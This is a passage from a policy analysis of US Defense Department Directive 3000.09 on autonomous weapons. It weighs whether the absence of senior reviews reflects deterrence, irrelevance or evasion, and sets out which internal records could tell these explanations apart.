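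Other changes tightened the rules. Weapons with an automatic mode lost the semi-autonomous exemption, and every weapon must now keep its engagements within the area, as well as the time, that its commander intends. One substantive revision is also too few to establish a trend, since the 2017 amendment left the exemptions unchanged. The next update will be more informative, particularly if it again extends the exemptions to something the services have not yet fielded.

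### Why nobody seemed to use the senior review

Gubrud expected senior approval of lethal autonomous weapons to be nothing extraordinary, since the directive set out guidelines for granting it. The public record through 2022 shows no weapon submitted for that review, so he was evidently wrong to expect it to be routine. If the services had submitted one weapon every three years on average, at random times, the chance of seeing none in nine years would have been about 5 percent.

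Zero reviews could mean that the review requirement deterred program offices from proposing autonomous weapons, in which case the directive constrained them considerably. It could also mean that the offices had none to propose, in which case the requirement was irrelevant.

Allen sees the review as a deterrent. In his CSIS commentary, he calls it "incredibly rigorous" and suggests that the strongest proof of its rigor may be that "no DOD organization has even tried." But the lack of attempts doesn't prove rigor, because organizations may simply have had no need for the review. Horowitz, who knows the process from the inside, describes the same review as a simple checklist.

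The two descriptions are partly compatible. Allen counts 11 requirements, each needing considerable evidence. Even if every one restates an existing rule, an ambitious program manager would rather avoid collecting that evidence for three of the Pentagon's top officials.

Better evidence for deterrence comes from people who thought the directive was stricter than it is. Horowitz writes that such misreadings created "imaginary — and then real — barriers" to development. One of Allen's two examples from 2021 is Colonel Pelini's remark about defenses against drones.

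General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, which was responsible for modernizing the Army's weapons, said that a person has to be in the decision-making process when a weapon has a lethal effect on another human. Allen treats this as a misconception about the policy. But Murray was describing where "I draw the line," and added only that he thought his line was "well within our current policies," which it was. He may have understood the directive and preferred to be stricter.

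Pelini's mistake is more revealing, because the directive expressly exempts some of the defenses he worked on. If the exemption was supposed to reassure the people who build such weapons, it failed with him. The directive may have held back the defensive systems it was written to allow, at least in some offices. This would count against the charge that it constrained nothing, though the constraint would have been unintended.

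Neither Horowitz nor Allen names a weapon that an office canceled or redesigned because of the directive. Both want the department to correct the misreadings, and Horowitz also wants it to adopt more autonomy, which gives him some reason to emphasize the barriers. Any restraint that came from the mistaken belief in a ban should fade as officials explain that there isn't one.

There is also evidence that the categories were irrelevant. Just Security observes that militaries often limit autonomy because the technology still has weaknesses, such as vulnerability to hacking and unexpected reactions to surroundings. American reluctance also predates the directive. In 1991, before any policy on autonomy existed, the Pentagon canceled Tacit Rainbow, a missile designed to circle over a battlefield and attack enemy radars, much as Israel's Harpy does. It did so largely because of cost and technical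 problems. If similar problems persisted after 2012, the services would have had few such weapons to propose, whether or not a review was required.

According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon official told civil society groups in January 2023 that the department was "constantly having conversations about weapon systems" to see whether they should be reviewed. This suggests that the directive was at least not being ignored. Offices that discuss how to classify a weapon may also change its design so that it doesn't need review, or they may evade review by changing only the paperwork. Either response would leave the number of reviews at zero.

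Internal records could separate the three explanations, because each predicts something different.

| Evidence | If the review deterred | If the review was irrelevant | If offices evaded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early and late drafts of a weapon's requirements | An autonomous attack mode disappears, and the file gives the review as the reason | No such mode ever appears | The mode stays, under another name |
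| Written reasons for claiming an exemption | They describe a redesign | They are short, and the weapon plainly qualifies | They stretch words such as "local" or "defending" |
| Requests for advice from the working group | Several, followed by changes to the weapon | Few, because few cases are doubtful | Few, although doubtful cases exist |
| Submissions after the 2023 clarification | They rise soon, especially if a supposed ban was the obstacle | They rise only when the technology improves | They stay low while autonomous weapons reach the field |

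The written reasons that the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) calls for are the most promising of these. Congress or an inspector general could ask to see them without making any weapon's design public. For the decade before 2023, researchers would have to rely on old requirements documents and interviews with the people who ran the programs.

Project Whiplash, a current effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, may test whether the categories constrain practice. Just Security mentions it as a project that could eventually produce a fully autonomous weapon. If the department moves it into formal development with a mode that selects its own targets, the program office will have to seek senior approval, obtain a waiver, drop the mode, or record that the weapon only defends uncrewed craft. If the office records this for a craft that it plans to send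 out to attack enemy boats, that would be strong evidence that it was evading review and that the exemption had grown too wide.
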